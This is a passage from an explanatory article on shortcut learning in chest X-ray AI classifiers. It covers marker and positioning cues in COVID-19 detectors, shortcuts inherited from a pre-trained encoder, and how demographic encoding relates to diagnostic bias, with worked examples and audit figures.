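| Positive scan receives the negative scan's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative scan receives the positive scan's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Shoulders move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, the researchers replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size in each scan. None of these replacements lowered the positive scan's score as much as swapping the marker did. For each of the other two edits, only four of the 1,000 patches had a larger effect. Both scans had a marker after the swap, so the presence of lettering can't explain why one score fell and the other rose.

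No edit in the table moved the probability across 50%, so counting changed labels would have shown no effect. These results are for individual scans and don't show how often markers or positioning determine a diagnosis.

### Combining the evidence

The edits alone show that the classifier responds to markers and positioning. Calling these features shortcuts also requires the comparison of the collections, which showed that markers and positioning differed between positive and negative scans for reasons unrelated to the disease. The edits and the comparison must be combined with the external tests to give reason to think that such shortcuts caused much of the drop in performance at new hospitals.

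Even the combined evidence doesn't show how much of the drop came from markers and how much from positioning or some unnoticed difference. To measure the effect of the markers, a researcher could erase them from all the training scans, retrain the classifier, and see how much the external AUC rises.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared on the external test and shortcuts may explain part of the rest. An external test can't reveal a shortcut that works in both datasets. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the other dataset, and the difference in positioning appeared in both. The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers didn't directly measure how much real disease contributed.

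In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative scans. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports careful collection. It tested whether networks that each look for one suspected cue could separate positive from negative scans. Differences in sharpness and contrast distinguished the two in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain cues that the study didn't test.

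### Shortcuts inherited from an encoder

Builders of many newer classifiers train only a small decision layer on top of a pre-trained encoder. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined whether shortcuts can come from the encoder. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions.

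The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, using the NIH scans and the same public collection of positive scans as DeGrave and colleagues. That collection also contains some negative scans. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but gave false alarms on 10 of the 25 negative test scans from the public collection (40%). With so few scans, the true rate is uncertain.

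To see what the encoder itself responded to, they explained why it represented two scans as similar. The similarity is the sum of the products of the scans' deep features. Their method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each deep feature among the parts of its scan, then multiplies the shares:

share of parts i and j = Σ_k R_ik · R′_jk

where R_ik is part i's share of deep feature k in the first scan, and R′_jk is part j's share in the second. Suppose one deep feature equals 2 in both scans, with 1.5 coming from text and 0.5 from the lungs. The similarity is 4, of which the two pieces of text together account for 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the two pairs of lungs for only 0.25.

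In the examples Kauffmann and colleagues show, the similarity between COVID-positive scans came from text-like annotations. This explanation is another kind of attribution map and needs an independent test. They ran one on ordinary CLIP, using photographs of trucks. Adding a logo to every photograph lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%.

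A clean dataset for the final training step may not remove such a dependence. Suppose an encoder has one useful deep feature:

h = signs of disease + 3 × text

If the builder trains the decision layer on scans without text, h measures only disease and gets a large positive weight. Nothing in the data shows that h also responds to text. At a hospital that prints text on its scans, h rises by 3 and healthy patients appear ill to the classifier.

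Adding text to half the scans of each class would help if another deep feature responded to text alone, because the decision layer could then subtract that feature. If the encoder has no such feature, the layer can't separate disease from text. Retraining the whole encoder might help, as it did for SWAG in the background tests.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the encoder so that each new classifier doesn't need its own repair. Their X-ray experiment doesn't test the case where the classifier's training data is clean, because nearly all the negative training scans came from NIH and all the positive ones from the other collection. The classifier could have learned a new shortcut from that difference as well as inheriting one from the encoder.

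### Sex and race in a scan

A researcher can see text on a scan and erase it. Earlier work cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) found that networks can also predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, though clinicians cannot. Nobody knows exactly what to edit in the image to remove that information.

A network's ability to predict race does not show that a diagnosis depends on race. A separate network trained to predict race may learn features that the diagnostic network lacks, and the diagnostic network may not use race even if its own deep features reveal it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that race was about as apparent in the deep features of single-disease classifiers as in those of a network trained on ImageNet. The paper takes this as a sign that the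 classifiers had learned little or no racial shortcut.

Different error rates across racial groups also don't prove that a classifier uses race. Suppose a classifier gives four healthy patients in group A scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four ill ones 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In group B, every score is 0.2 higher. The classifier ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both AUCs are 1. But with a shared threshold of 0.45, it gives no false alarms in group A and two in group B. The higher scores could come from the classifier using race, or from differences in age, equipment or how the hospital took the scans.

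*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found this pattern in an audit of 117 chest X-ray models. On MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of scans, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 had one in their false-alarm rates. On a second collection, CheXpert, 54 did. The results for sex varied between collections.

| Collection | Models tested | Significant sex difference in AUC | Significant sex difference in false alarms |
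|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The audit also compared patients within the same hospital, and the racial difference in false alarms was significant for 114 models. It remained significant for 88 when the audit also matched patients by age and X-ray angle, so these factors don't fully explain the difference for most models. The drop from 114 to 88 is hard to interpret because smaller groups make any difference harder to detect. For the same reason, AUCs may have differed between groups even where the audit found no significant difference. When it compared the sexes within hospitals, a typical model needed an AUC difference of about 0.035 to reach significance.

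A more direct test removes the demographic information from the deep features and measures whether the diagnoses change. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applies this approach to large pre-trained X-ray encoders. It uses linear probes on 15,000 patients to measure how clearly each encoder represents a demographic attribute. It also measures how much more often a classifier labels ill patients healthy in one group than in another, before and after erasing information from the deep features.

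If erasing sex leaves every diagnosis unchanged, the decision layer did not rely on the erased information. A change in the diagnoses is harder to interpret, because the same deep features may also carry signs of disease. For example, men and women differ in average heart size, so erasing the direction that separates them could also remove evidence of an enlarged heart. Comparing how well the classifier detects enlarged hearts among women before and after the erasure would show whether it also removed useful medical information.
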